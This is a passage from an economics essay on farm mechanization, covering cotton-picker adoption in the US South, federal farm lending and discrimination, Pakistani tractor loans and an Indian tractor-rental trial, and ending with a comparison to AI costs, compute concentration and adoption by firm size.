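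Analysts at International Harvester estimated that a mechanical picker would be cheaper than people once hand picking cost more than about $2.50 per 100 pounds. A 500-pound bale of cleaned cotton took about 1,500 pounds of cotton as picked, because two-thirds of the weight was seed. On that basis, the cost of harvesting one bale was:

By hand in 1940: 15 × $0.57 = $8.55

By hand in 1948: 15 × $2.80 = $42.00

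By machine, at the break-even price: 15 × $2.50 = $37.50

John and Mack Rust demonstrated a working cotton picker in the early 1930s. At 1930s wages, it would have cost planters several times as much as hand picking, so even a more reliable machine would have had few buyers. By 1948 machine picking was cheaper than hand picking, but only by $4.50 a bale.

The first labor shortage began before mechanical cotton pickers were sold commercially. International Harvester announced a practical picker late in 1942, but the next year the War Production Board refused it permission to build a factory, and commercial production began only in 1948. *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe* (Jerome 2020) describes how planters and officials in the Mississippi Delta turned to mechanization after Black workers' departure had raised labor costs. The rival explanation is therefore largely right for 1940 to 1948, when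 higher pay elsewhere attracted workers and their absence made planters want machines.

It is less clear that wages explain the company's decision to produce the picker. In *Second Emancipation*, a review of Donald Holley's history of the machine, Heinicke (2002) points out that nobody in 1942 knew wages would stay high. They had fallen back after the First World War, and landowners could reasonably have expected them to do so again.

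### How the picker spread after 1948

Planters in the West bought mechanical cotton pickers first, and those in the Southeast bought them last. In *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, Grove and Heinicke (2003) estimated growers' expected costs of picking by hand and by machine, including the cost of recruiting and transporting workers and the lower quality of machine-picked cotton. The table combines these estimates, in 1960 cents per pound of cleaned cotton, with dates from Heinicke and Grove's study of the machine's spread.

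| | Machine, 1949 | Hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | Hand, 1964 | Machines picked 10% of crop | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 | 1951 | 11 |
| Delta states | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 1960 | 9 |

The order of adoption fits the costs, but hand picking became cheaper over the period too. In the Delta states it cost 9.0 cents by 1960, less than machine picking had cost in 1949. If machines had not improved, planters there might have had little reason to keep buying them. (Wages would probably have fallen less, though, because planters would have needed more pickers.)

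Machine costs fell partly because each acre produced more. Average yields rose by 74 percent between the late 1940s and the early 1960s, so the owner of a picker could spread its price over more cotton. Federal limits on cotton acreage contributed to this by leading farmers to use more fertilizer and farm their best land more intensively. In 1946 Congress also funded a research program to adapt the cotton plant, growing methods and cotton gins to the machine. International Harvester estimated in 1947 that it could sell 7,113 pickers, and by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000.

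Even where the machine was cheaper, some planters waited. Hopson Plantation picked its whole crop with experimental machines from 1944, but Lee Wilson and Company, with 50,000 acres in Arkansas, started using machines to pick only in the late 1950s. Until then, workers usually thinned and weeded better than machines or chemicals could, so planters still needed them in early summer. Some planters also felt obliged to keep families they had long employed. Credit also mattered. Heinicke and Grove describe the typical buyer as a landowner with high yields and either large savings or the ability to borrow.

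### Did workers leave, or did machines replace them?

Economists distinguish between "pull", where better jobs drew workers away, and "push", where planters needed fewer of them. Both reduce the amount of cotton picked by hand, but pull raises wages because planters have to pay more to keep the remaining workers, while push lowers wages.

Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev (1986) attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher pay outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machines. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, also argues that Delta farms mechanized after their workers had moved away, but attributes 60 percent of the decline to higher pay elsewhere and 40 percent to cheaper machines. However, real pay for picking fell by 31 percent from 1949 to 1964, which is hard to explain if higher pay elsewhere was the main cause in those years.

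Grove and Heinicke reached nearly the opposite result for 12 states over that period, as did their later study of the South alone.

| | Higher pay outside farming | Cheaper machines | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Kislev | 79% | 21% | These two causes combined |
| Holley | 60% | 40% | These two causes combined |
| Grove and Heinicke, 12 states | 4% | 47% | The whole decline |
| Heinicke and Grove, South only | 11% | 41% | The whole decline |

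The last column accounts for some of the disagreement. When Grove and Heinicke copied the main features of Peterson and Kislev's model, they found that outside pay explained 26 percent of the whole decline and machines 10 percent. That is close to the original three-to-one ratio, but the two factors together leave most of the decline unexplained.

The studies also cover different years. Peterson and Kislev started in 1930, but nobody could buy a picker until 1948, so they estimated the earlier cost of machine picking from what farmers paid to harvest wheat. Grove and Heinicke suggest that the 79 percent figure may fit the war years better than the 1950s. That seems right, since workers were scarce during the war and planters had no machine to replace them.

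Grove and Heinicke's own estimates for the effect of outside pay are not very reliable. In some versions of their model, higher pay outside farming appears to increase hand picking, which makes little sense. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of separating the effects of outside wages and cotton yields, which moved closely together. The result for machine costs is more consistent across versions, except in the one that copied the earlier model. It seems safe to conclude that machines pushed many workers out after 1949, but not that better jobs had almost no effect.

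Subsidies still mattered in this later period. From 1956 to 1958 and again in 1964, the federal Soil Bank program paid farmers to take land out of cotton. Heinicke and Grove estimate that in the South this cut hand-picking work by about 16 percent in the years the program operated, compared with an average decline of 7.2 percent a year over the whole period. They could measure only whether the program was running, so the estimate may include the effects of other events, such as the very wet harvests of 1957 and 1958 in the Delta. Falling cotton prices accounted for 24 percent of the southern decline. Neither cause fits an account in which only factory jobs and machines reduced hand picking.

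### Did the feared calamity happen?

In the 1930s, newspapers predicted that the mechanical picker would put hundreds of thousands of people out of work. Matthews concludes that this never happened, because the fields were "largely empty" by the time the machine arrived. That is a reasonable account for people who had already left for wartime factory jobs. The machine did not displace them, and many of them earned more and escaped a system that had kept them poor.

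But many tenants had lost their places before the war. Matthews reports that the share of Delta cropland farmed by tenants fell from 81.9 percent in 1930 to 58.2 percent in 1940, and attributes much of the fall to the AAA. The owners of Hopson Plantation had replaced most of their tenants with day labor by 1940, four years before machines picked the whole crop. A study that began in 1944 would have found few tenants there for the machine to displace.

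Farms still had workers in 1948. By Matthews's own account, people picked the entire Louisiana crop by hand that year. According to Heinicke, 31 percent of southern Black workers were employed in agriculture in 1950. Some of them left farm work willingly over the next two decades, but others had no choice. Mae Bertha Carter, whom Grove and Heinicke quote, remembered the arrival of the mechanical pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm".

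The harvest-labor studies cannot show how these workers fared, because they measure cotton picked by hand and do not follow the pickers. Grove and Heinicke think many of those who stayed behind did badly, since parts of the old cotton belt remain among the poorest rural areas in the country. The government had paid to adapt cotton farming to the machine, but proposals to help displaced farmworkers retrain or move never became law.

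## Loans, cooperatives and machine rental for farmers without capital

Most of the government credit that could pay for a tractor in the 1930s went to farmers with collateral. Other schemes tried to reach farmers without collateral by lending on easier terms, controlling who could use a machine, or letting them rent one by the hour. Lending and rental helped some small farmers, but none of the schemes did much to protect people who worked on somebody else's farm.

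### The Farm Security Administration

The Farm Security Administration (FSA), a federal agency set up in 1937, lent to farm families that banks and other federal lenders had turned away. Tenants and croppers could apply for a "rehabilitation" loan to buy seed, tools or livestock, such as a mule. The loan was typically a few hundred dollars at 5 percent interest, repayable over up to five years. In return, the family followed a yearly farm and household plan and accepted visits from an FSA supervisor. These families had no land to offer as collateral, so the FSA relied partly on supervision to reduce the risk of a bad year.

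The agency also lent to groups of neighbors who wanted to share a tractor or a breeding bull. Together, six croppers with 20 acres each would have reached the 120-acre threshold in the earlier tractor example. But they would still have needed their landlords' consent, and all six would have wanted to plow in the same few weeks.

Larger loans under the Bankhead-Jones Farm Tenant Act of 1937 let tenants, croppers and farm laborers buy land. A loan could cover the full price of a farm and ran for 40 years at 3 percent. On a $5,000 farm the yearly payment was $216, compared with $679 on a ten-year loan at 6 percent. A committee of three local farmers had to approve each applicant. The act required officials to prefer, where practicable, people who could make a down payment or already owned livestock and equipment, which favored a share tenant with a mule over a cropper without one.

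The land program could reach only a small share of tenants. Congress authorized $10 million for its first year, $25 million for its second and up to $50 million a year after that. At $5,000 a farm, $50 million would buy 10,000 farms a year, and at that rate reaching all of the country's tenant farmers, about 2.9 million in 1935, would have taken almost 290 years. In its first decade the program lent about $293 million to some 47,000 families. Rehabilitation loans reached several hundred thousand families, but few were large enough to buy a tractor.

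In 1933 alone, by Matthews's figures, the AAA paid farmers $179 million to plow up 10.5 million acres of growing cotton, about 18 times the first year's budget for tenant land purchases. The 1936 conservation law authorized up to $500 million a year in payments to farmers.

Most land buyers did repay their loans, helped by high wartime crop prices. The Farm Bureau and many southern planters opposed the agency anyway, partly because a tenant with a federal loan depended less on a landlord. The agency had also let borrowers in Alabama include the poll tax, a fee for voting, in their household budgets. Critics in Congress called this political meddling and attacked the agency's cooperative farms as socialist. A House committee led by Harold Cooley of North Carolina investigated the agency in 1943, and Congress cut its budget and ordered it to close the cooperative farms. In 1946 Congress replaced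 it with the Farmers Home Administration, which kept the loans for buying family farms.

The program continued to turn selected tenants into landowners, but its experiments in group ownership ended, and sharecroppers still had few allies in Congress.

### Discrimination in federal farm lending

The new agency still relied on county officials and committees of local farmers, who in the South were overwhelmingly white. In 1965 the US Commission on Civil Rights found that Black borrowers generally got smaller loans than white borrowers, with more of the money going to living costs and less to land and equipment. Such a loan could keep a Black family farming for another year without helping it buy a machine.

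Officials could also discriminate by delaying loans. A farmer who needs seed money in March and gets it in July has lost most of the growing season. Federal judge Paul Friedman reviewed the evidence in 1999 and noted that officials in several southeastern states took three times as long, on average, to process a Black farmer's application as a white farmer's.

The case before Friedman was *Pigford v. Glickman*, which Black farmers had brought against the Department of Agriculture in 1997. Under the 1999 settlement, most claimants could choose a simplified process with a low standard of proof, and those who succeeded got $50,000 and cancellation of some of their federal farm debts. About 15,600 of roughly 22,700 claimants won, and the total cost was a little over $1 billion. A second settlement in 2010 provided $1.25 billion for the tens of thousands of others who had missed the deadline,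 and about 18,000 of them received payments. Native American farmers settled a similar lawsuit that year for $760 million.

In 2021 Congress approved about $4 billion to pay off the federal farm debts of Black and other minority farmers. White farmers sued, and courts blocked the program. In 2022 Congress repealed it and replaced it with a fund for anyone who had experienced discrimination in the Agriculture Department's farm lending. The fund paid about $2 billion to 43,000 people in 2024.

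These sums are large, but they came decades late for many families. A $50,000 payment in 1999 could not restore a farm lost in 1975, or the income and borrowing power that would have come with it. Friedman acknowledged that the settlement could not undo all the past discrimination. The record also suggests that opening a loan program to everyone is not enough when the applicants' more powerful neighbors decide on applications.

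### The Rust brothers' plans for the cotton picker

John and Mack Rust, who had both picked cotton as boys in Texas, tried to protect workers by controlling their mechanical cotton picker. John, a socialist, expected the machine to put many people out of work, and the brothers wanted its profits to help those people.

According to Matthews, the brothers first offered the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union control over the picker's marketing. The union couldn't afford to accept. John Rust also proposed that state and federal governments help introduce the picker and use part of the profits for social insurance and new rural industries, but no such partnership formed. The brothers lent early machines free to cooperative farms, including the Delta Cooperative Farm in Mississippi.

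The Rusts' most ambitious idea was to lease the picker instead of selling it. Planters who leased it would have to pay a minimum wage, limit working hours, stop using child labor and let workers bargain collectively. The Rusts would take the machine back from any planter who broke these terms. The AAA rarely punished landlords for breaking its contract, but it had to please planters in Congress and the Rusts did not.

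They gave up the idea because they thought that it would create a market for someone else's picker. Let h be the cost of picking a bale by hand, m the cost of picking it with the Rust machine, n the cost with a rival machine, and c the extra cost of the lease's conditions. A planter who cares only about money will accept the lease if it beats both alternatives:

m + c < h and m + c < n

**c < the smaller of (h − m) and (n − m)**

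In the 1948 figures from the last section, hand picking cost $42.00 a bale and machine picking $37.50, so without a rival machine, the Rusts' lease could have imposed conditions costing planters up to $4.50 a bale. If another company had sold an equally good machine without conditions, the Rusts could not have required anything that cost planters money. If the rival machine had cost $2 a bale more to use, the Rusts could have required planters to spend up to $2 a bale on better wages.

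In the 1930s, low wages were a bigger obstacle to the Rusts' cotton picker than rivals were, because picking by hand was still much cheaper than using a machine would have been. Patents would not have kept rivals away for long, because a different design also worked. The Rusts' machine pulled cotton from the plant with smooth, wet spindles, while International Harvester succeeded with barbed ones, which John Rust had considered and rejected.

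A law that covered every planter would have avoided the problem, because nobody could have escaped it by changing suppliers. Congress passed a national minimum wage in 1938, but it excluded farmworkers until 1966.

In 1938 the Rust brothers set up the Rust Foundation instead of using restrictive leases. It was meant to own all their patents and all the stock of their company, and to spend the profits on relief and retraining for displaced sharecroppers and farm laborers. No one on the staff, including the brothers, could earn more than ten times the lowest employee's pay. This plan let them sell on ordinary terms, so it did not drive buyers to a rival. But it depended on profits that the company never made.

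In 1939 the company planned to build six machines but had none ready when the harvest began. One did some picking late in the season, which revealed serious faults. The company ran out of money the next year, before the brothers could fix them, and went bankrupt. The foundation never owned the invention. John Rust redesigned the picker during the war and licensed it to larger manufacturers. They had made about 3,500 by 1953, but International Harvester had sold 8,857 by then.

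Matthews concludes that a company has to succeed commercially before it can use its position to help anyone. That is true of the foundation, but even success might not have produced enough money. The number of southern tenants fell by 729,000 between 1930 and 1950. If each of the 3,500 machines had earned the foundation $1,000, the total of $3.5 million would have come to less than $5 for each tenant in that decline. John Rust seems to have understood this, since he told a reporter in 1936 that cooperatives and the foundation's help were "mere drops in the bucket" compared with the misery that displacement would cause.

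### Subsidized tractor loans in Pakistan

Pakistan's government encouraged farmers to buy tractors in the 1960s and 1970s with cheap loans and favorable import terms. The state-owned Agricultural Development Bank did much of the lending, and the World Bank helped finance it. In 1975 John McInerney and Graham Donaldson published a World Bank study, *The Consequences of Farm Tractors in Pakistan*, based on a survey of farmers who had borrowed to buy tractors. Kaneda (1977), in *Interactions between Agrarian Structure and Agricultural Innovations in Pakistan*, reports that the surveyed farms grew from an average of 45 acres before the tractor to 109 acres afterward.

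| Where the added land came from | Share | Acres per farm |
|---|---|---|
| Land the owner had previously rented out | Just over 40% | About 27 |
| Land newly rented from others | 24% | About 15 |
| Land nobody had cultivated before | 22% | About 14 |
| Land newly purchased | About 12% | About 8 |

Only the 14 previously uncultivated acres were a clear gain for the country's farming. Kaneda argues that the other acres came at the expense of tenants and sharecroppers, either the buyer's own or those on other farms. This is clearest for the 27 acres that owners took back, and less clear for the purchased land, because some sellers may have farmed it themselves and left by choice.

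Kaneda gives only acreage, so the number of families displaced has to be estimated. If each family had farmed 10 acres, taking back 27 acres per tractor would have removed two or three families. With plots of 5 acres, it would have removed five or six. Some of these families may have stayed on as hired workers. In a thesis on farm mechanization in Pakistan, Bashir Ahmad also found that tractors led to large-scale eviction of tenants. Tractor farms used more hired labor per acre than bullock farms, but more of it was casual and less of it permanent. Cotton landlords had made much the same switch when they replaced sharecroppers with day labor.

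The before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the farms' growth the loans caused. Landowners chose whether to apply for tractor loans, and those who already planned to take back land from tenants had more reason to apply. Farming was also becoming more profitable because of new wheat and rice varieties, fertilizer subsidies, private wells and government price supports, so even landowners without tractors had reasons to take back land. A better study would have compared borrowers with similar applicants who did not get a loan or who got one several years later.

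Even so, the loans probably had some effect. Working 109 acres with bullocks would have taken many more animals and workers, and the tractor let one owner manage without tenants. But some of the 64 acres would probably have changed hands anyway, and the survey does not show how many.

National figures show a similar pattern but don't establish its cause. Between the 1960 and 1972 agricultural censuses, the number of farms of up to 3 hectares (about 7 acres) fell by 45 percent, from 2.99 million to 1.64 million, while the number in every larger group rose. The agricultural workforce grew from 7.57 million to 11.88 million between the population counts of 1961 and 1972, so people had not simply left farming for better jobs. In 1972, farms of 20 to 60 hectares had 0.38 tractors per 100 hectares, more than nine times as many as the smallest farms. The share of cropland that farms fertilized varied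 much less with their size, probably because a farmer can buy fertilizer one bag at a time.

The study did not stop the tractor program. *Farm mechanization in Pakistan* (Lockwood, 1981) reports that the country imported an average of 4,040 tractors a year from 1966 to 1975 and about 15,000 a year after that, and that the imported models became more powerful. In May 1975 the World Bank adopted a policy against supporting projects where land rights would give high-income groups a major share of the benefits. It made an exception where gains in output or the balance of payments were "overriding considerations". A tractor program that raised food production could have qualified for that exception.

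Later evidence suggests that the bank's loans would have done more good if more of the money had gone to small landholders. *The Impact of Farm Credit in Pakistan* (2001) used household survey data and allowed for differences between borrowers and other farmers. It found that loans from the Agricultural Development Bank raised welfare more for small landholders than for large ones, but that large landholders received most of the money. It also concluded that the bank was not a cost-effective way to deliver rural credit.

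The *Small Farmers Credit Project* of the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency, offered loans through the same bank to small farmers, tenants and landless laborers for irrigation, land improvement and equipment. Credit officers traveled to remote areas instead of waiting for applicants. This addressed distance and the bank's preference for large landowners, but a tenant who borrowed for equipment could still lose the land they needed to use it on.

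### A randomized trial of machine rental in India

A government can subsidize a few hours of tractor use instead of helping a farmer buy a tractor. Caunedo and Kala (2021), in *Mechanizing Agriculture*, tested this with about 7,100 farmers in 190 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. The median farmer cultivated 2 acres. A large equipment company ran rental centers in the area, and farmers could phone a center to order a tractor with a driver.

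In 2019 the researchers gave each farmer a scratch card that randomly determined whether they received a subsidy. Farmers with less than 4 acres could win 2,100 rupees, enough to rent the most commonly hired equipment for about two hours. Those with 4 acres or more could win 3,500 rupees, enough for about three hours. Some winners got the whole amount in rental vouchers, and others got half of it in cash. Every farmer received the same price list and phone number, so differences between the groups should reflect the money rather than better information.

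About 11 percent of farmers without a subsidy used the rental centers. Offering the full voucher raised this share by 33 percentage points. Total machine use rose by about 1.4 hours per acre, so the company's tractors did not just replace those rented from neighbors. Giving half the subsidy in cash had about the same effect on total machine use.

The effects on labor were surprisingly large. This table shows the days worked per acre over the season on unsubsidized farms, and how much that differed on farms offered the full voucher.

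| | Days per acre without subsidy | Change with voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the family | 14.5 | −2.3 |
| Women in the family | 9.0 | −1.5 |
| Hired men | 27.8 | No statistically clear change |
| Hired women | 38.0 | −4.4 |

Farmers used the machines almost entirely to prepare the soil, but hired women lost work later in the season. Women did much of the weeding, and repeated deep plowing leaves fewer weeds. The plowing also makes straighter rows, so the family may need less time to supervise the workers it still hires. Men in the family supervised farm labor in nearly 90 percent of households, and hired men did so in only about 3 percent.

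The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. If the voucher affected only the additional third of farmers who used the rental centers, men in those families must have cut their farm work by almost half after about four more hours of machine time per acre, which is a lot to expect from plowing. The estimate for hired women is also imprecise, with a 95 percent range from less than 1 day per acre to about 8.

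Effects on income are even less certain. Caunedo and Kala found no clear increase in farm revenue. They report a gain in households' non-farm income of 3.6 percent in their introduction but about 40 percent in their results section. The larger figure comes from comparing how much each household's income changed over the study. A simple comparison of income levels at the end showed no statistically clear difference. The families probably gained at least some free time, since they needed fewer days to farm the same land.

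### Comparing rental with ownership

Renting removes the threshold that kept small farms from owning tractors. The $1,000 tractor in the earlier example costs $180 a year to own, or 60 cents an acre if its owner plows 300 acres a year, including neighbors' land. Suppose the owner charges neighbors $1.10 an acre, which also covers the driver, travel and some profit. Each customer saves $1.50 an acre in other costs, for a net gain of 40 cents an acre, whether the farm has 15 acres or 150. The customer also needs no collateral, because the owner keeps the tractor.

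Renting also takes far less cash than buying. In the Karnataka trial, the average farmer's machine rental for a season, including fuel and the driver, cost about 4.6 percent of the purchase price, according to a January 2022 draft by Caunedo and Kala. Interest and depreciation alone on the $1,000 tractor came to 18 percent of its price each year.

Rental markets have also grown without a subsidy for every customer. *Rural mechanization for equitable development* (Lewis, Biggs and Justice, 2022) cites research showing that small farms can compete with large ones when they can hire machine services. In Bangladesh, cheap Chinese engines spread from the 1980s after modest early government support, and people used them for irrigation, plowing, crop processing and transport. In Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya, newer services let farmers order a tractor by text message or phone app.

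But somebody has to own the machine, and the owner may capture much of the benefit. If a village has only one tractor, its owner can charge almost the full $1.50 an acre that the tractor saves. Lewis and colleagues describe how traders in South India invested in wells and sold water to nearby farmers, which made the traders richer and more powerful. A second tractor nearby would limit what the first owner could charge, but there may not be enough work for two. With only 150 acres to plow, each would cost $1.20 an acre before fuel, travel and the driver.

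The trial does not show that rental prevents evictions like those that followed Pakistan's tractor loans. Fewer than 2 percent of the Karnataka households rented land for farming, so there were few tenants to evict. The trial also lasted only one season, too short a time for many farms to expand. Rental can encourage expansion, because a landlord who can hire a tractor may no longer need tenants with bullocks. In Ghana, according to research that Lewis and colleagues cite, tractor plowing has accompanied the growth of large commercial farms and a scramble for land.

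The vouchers also did not bring machines to many farmers who had never used them. More than 92 percent of unsubsidized farmers already rented some equipment, and farmers who had rented none before the trial were no more likely than others to use a voucher. The trial is therefore better evidence of what happens when small farmers increase their use of machines than of how to reach the poorest farmers. *Toward Sustainable Agricultural Mechanization in Pakistan* (Custodio 2026) finds that mechanization there remains modest and uneven across regions and farming systems.

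Hired workers have no claim on the savings under either arrangement. The average farm in the trial had 3.3 acres, so a loss of 4.4 days per acre meant about 14 fewer days of work for hired women. If they earned 200 rupees a day, they lost about 2,900 rupees for each farm offered a full voucher, more than the average subsidy of 2,418 rupees. Some may have found other work, and the estimate of lost days is imprecise. Caunedo and Kala calculated that the subsidy raised welfare by 7.6 percent, but that figure covers only the farming households and leaves out any loss to the women they stopped hiring.

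## Where the comparison between farm machines and AI holds and where it fails

A farmer in Karnataka with 2 acres could use a tractor that somebody else owned. Most people use AI in a similar way, paying by the month or by the amount they use, while a company elsewhere owns the chips. A small business can therefore start using AI much more easily than a southern tenant farmer could buy a tractor. But the companies that build the leading models need far more money than any planter did.

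### Land and chips

| | Cotton farming, 1930s to 1950s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce asset | Land with a record of growing cotton | Chips, electric power, data and customers |
| Machine | Tractor, later the mechanical picker | AI models running in data centers |
| Smallest scale that pays | About 65 to 260 acres to own a tractor, by historians' estimates | About $20 a month for a user, billions of dollars a year for a developer of leading models |
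| Finance | Mortgages and other loans to farmers with collateral | Large technology companies' profits and investors' money |
| Work affected | Plowing, weeding and picking by tenants, croppers and day laborers | Writing, searching, analysis and other parts of office jobs |

Chips resemble land only in the short run. The supply of farmland was nearly fixed, but the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI. A planter who bought nothing for twenty years still had the land, but a company that stops buying chips soon falls behind because chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year.

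Within a single year, though, demand for computing power can exceed what the industry can install. The hourly price of renting GPUs, the main type of AI chip, rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were renting so many. Until new data centers open, chip owners gain from such a shortage much as landowners gain from scarce land.

Cotton farming had no real equivalent to an AI company's customers, because a bale sold at the market price no matter who had grown it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the company signed large contracts for more computing power. A new company with an equally good model but no customers would have to raise the money for such contracts from investors.

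### Who is in the tenants' position?

Employees are in much the same position as croppers and wage hands. The employer decides whether to use the machine and keeps the saving unless the contract provides otherwise. If the contract stayed the same, a cropper whose landlord bought a tractor still kept half the crop and gained some free time, but a salaried employee who finishes early can be given more work. Being able to take another job protects employees, and most have more choice than a cropper who lived in the landlord's house and owed the landlord money.

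Small firms that use AI are more like farmers who hire a tractor by the hour. They need no collateral, so the credit barriers of the 1930s hardly apply to them. Their main risk is that a supplier without competitors could charge almost as much as AI saves them, as the owner of a village's only tractor could. So far they have alternatives. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best freely available models that could run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the leading models.

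Some AI developers rent computing power from larger rivals, as tenant farmers rent land. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google, and Google also builds models that compete with Anthropic's. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center and part of another from xAI, another competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. A supplier that is also a competitor could decline to renew a contract and use the chips itself, just as landowners in Pakistan who bought tractors took back land they had rented out and farmed it themselves.

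Anthropic, however, is a customer that pays $15 billion a year, which gives it more bargaining power than a sharecropper had. It is closer to a modern farm tenant who rents from several landlords and can drop one of them. A start-up that rents a few hundred chips from one supplier has much less bargaining power, so the cotton comparison fits it better.

### The price of using AI

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that AI is cheap to start using. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks payments by 4.6 million small firms that bank with Chase. Firms that first paid for AI in 2019 typically started at about $50 a month, while those that began in 2024 started at about $20. The $1,000 tractor in the earlier example cost $180 a year to own, or 43 percent of what the average share tenant's family cleared in 1934. A $20 monthly subscription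 costs $240 a year, and if an hour of work is worth $25, it pays for itself by saving about ten hours a year.

The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, worked out the lowest cost of reaching various scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47 percent each quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is about one-thirteenth of what it was (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079). In January 2025 it cost 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

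The price of a given level of AI performance falls more slowly with time, from 66 percent a quarter when the level is new to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Even the slower rate cuts the price by almost four-fifths in a year. Tractor makers barely changed their prices between 1929 and 1933.

A business's bill may fall much less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose because the models got bigger, so a firm that always uses the newest model may save nothing. Firms also pay for failed attempts and for someone to check the work. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies are making large losses, so investors are paying part of their customers' costs. If investors stop, some of the price decline could reverse.

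Ordinary users of AI don't face the threshold that tractor buyers did, because a firm can buy AI in very small amounts. The firm can also cancel its subscription if AI isn't worth the money, whereas a farmer who regretted buying a tractor on credit still had to make the payments.

### The cost of building a leading model

Rapid price cuts make life harder for developers, because they shorten the time in which a model can earn back its cost. The tractor formula shows why, with subscribers in place of acres. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop, interest is 8 percent, and each subscriber brings in $120 a year after running costs. The number of subscribers needed to break even is:

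**N\* = p(r + 1/L) / s**

If the model lasts ten years: $1 billion × (0.08 + 0.10) / $120 = 1.5 million

If it lasts one year: $1 billion × (0.08 + 1.00) / $120 = 9 million

A tractor bought in 1935 could still plow in 1945, even if a better one was on sale. An AI developer whose model falls a year behind, however, may have to charge a small fraction of the original price, and so has to spend again to keep its customers.

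Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Much of that pays for running models for existing customers, so not all of it is a cost of entry, and a company could build a less capable model for much less. Still, the scale of spending suggests that very few new companies could compete with the leading developers.

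Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from the main manufacturers, including Nvidia, Google and Huawei, but not every chip.

The largest owners use only some of these chips to build leading models. They rent many to other companies and use others for tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 15 to 20 percent.

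That could change quickly. If the two companies had 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration, and doubts that such growth could continue unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Still, smaller developers would find it harder to rent chips well before the share got that high.

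### Adoption by firm size

If AI had a size threshold like the tractor's, few small firms would use it. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averages the results of the last six surveys up to early October 2026.

| Employees | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–19 | 20–49 | 50–99 | 100–249 | 250 or more |
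|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent of firms using AI | 23.3 | 21.1 | 22.1 | 23.8 | 27.9 | 33.5 | 40.7 |

Firms with up to four employees were about as likely to use AI as firms with 20 to 49, and the largest firms were less than twice as likely. This gap is far smaller than it was for tractors in Pakistan, though the measures differ. The AI figures also show no apparent firm size below which adoption stops being profitable.

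Small firms may be adding AI more slowly, though. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Willison's later averages show growth in every size group.

The gap in reported AI use between large and small firms is also hard to interpret. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, points out that a large firm is more likely to have some use of AI to report, even if it matters little to the business. If one employee in twenty used AI, regardless of firm size, about 19 percent of four-person firms would have at least one user, as would nearly every firm with 250 people. The farm census erred in the opposite direction, making tractors on large plantations look rarer than they were.

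Measured AI adoption also depends on whether firms or workers are counted. Allen reports that at the end of 2025, about 18 percent of US firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of workers were at firms that used some kind of AI. These figures come from different surveys that asked different questions, but much of the difference arises because firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers.

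### Data, skills and reorganization

A firm that subscribes to an AI tool also needs something for it to work on and people who know how to use it. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* argues that the benefits depend heavily on training, protected time to experiment and support from managers, and that people who already have advantages are more likely to get these. Similarly, the tractor vouchers in Karnataka did little to get farmers to hire a machine for the first time.

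There is decent evidence that money is no longer the main obstacle to adopting AI. JPMorganChase finds that small businesses with employees are more likely to pay for AI than those without, whatever their revenue. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) links surveys of Danish firms from 2023 and 2024 to government records of their workforces in 2022. Larger firms and those with better digital systems were more likely to use AI of all kinds. Firms with more science and engineering graduates were more likely to use tools such as machine learning and image recognition, while firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI.

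Because the workforce records predate the surveys, the firms' AI use in 2023 and 2024 cannot have caused these differences. But better-managed firms may both hire more graduates and adopt AI sooner, so the study doesn't prove that hiring graduates would lead a firm to adopt AI.

Firms that lack these complements can still use AI, but often for only a few things. In Britain, over half of the small and medium firms that answered a business survey in early 2026 used AI, up from about a third a year earlier, and most relied on general tools such as ChatGPT (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 percent of American firms with AI used it in no more than three areas of the business, most often sales and marketing. Only about one in ten firms answered that survey, so the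 figures could be off if firms interested in AI were more likely to respond.

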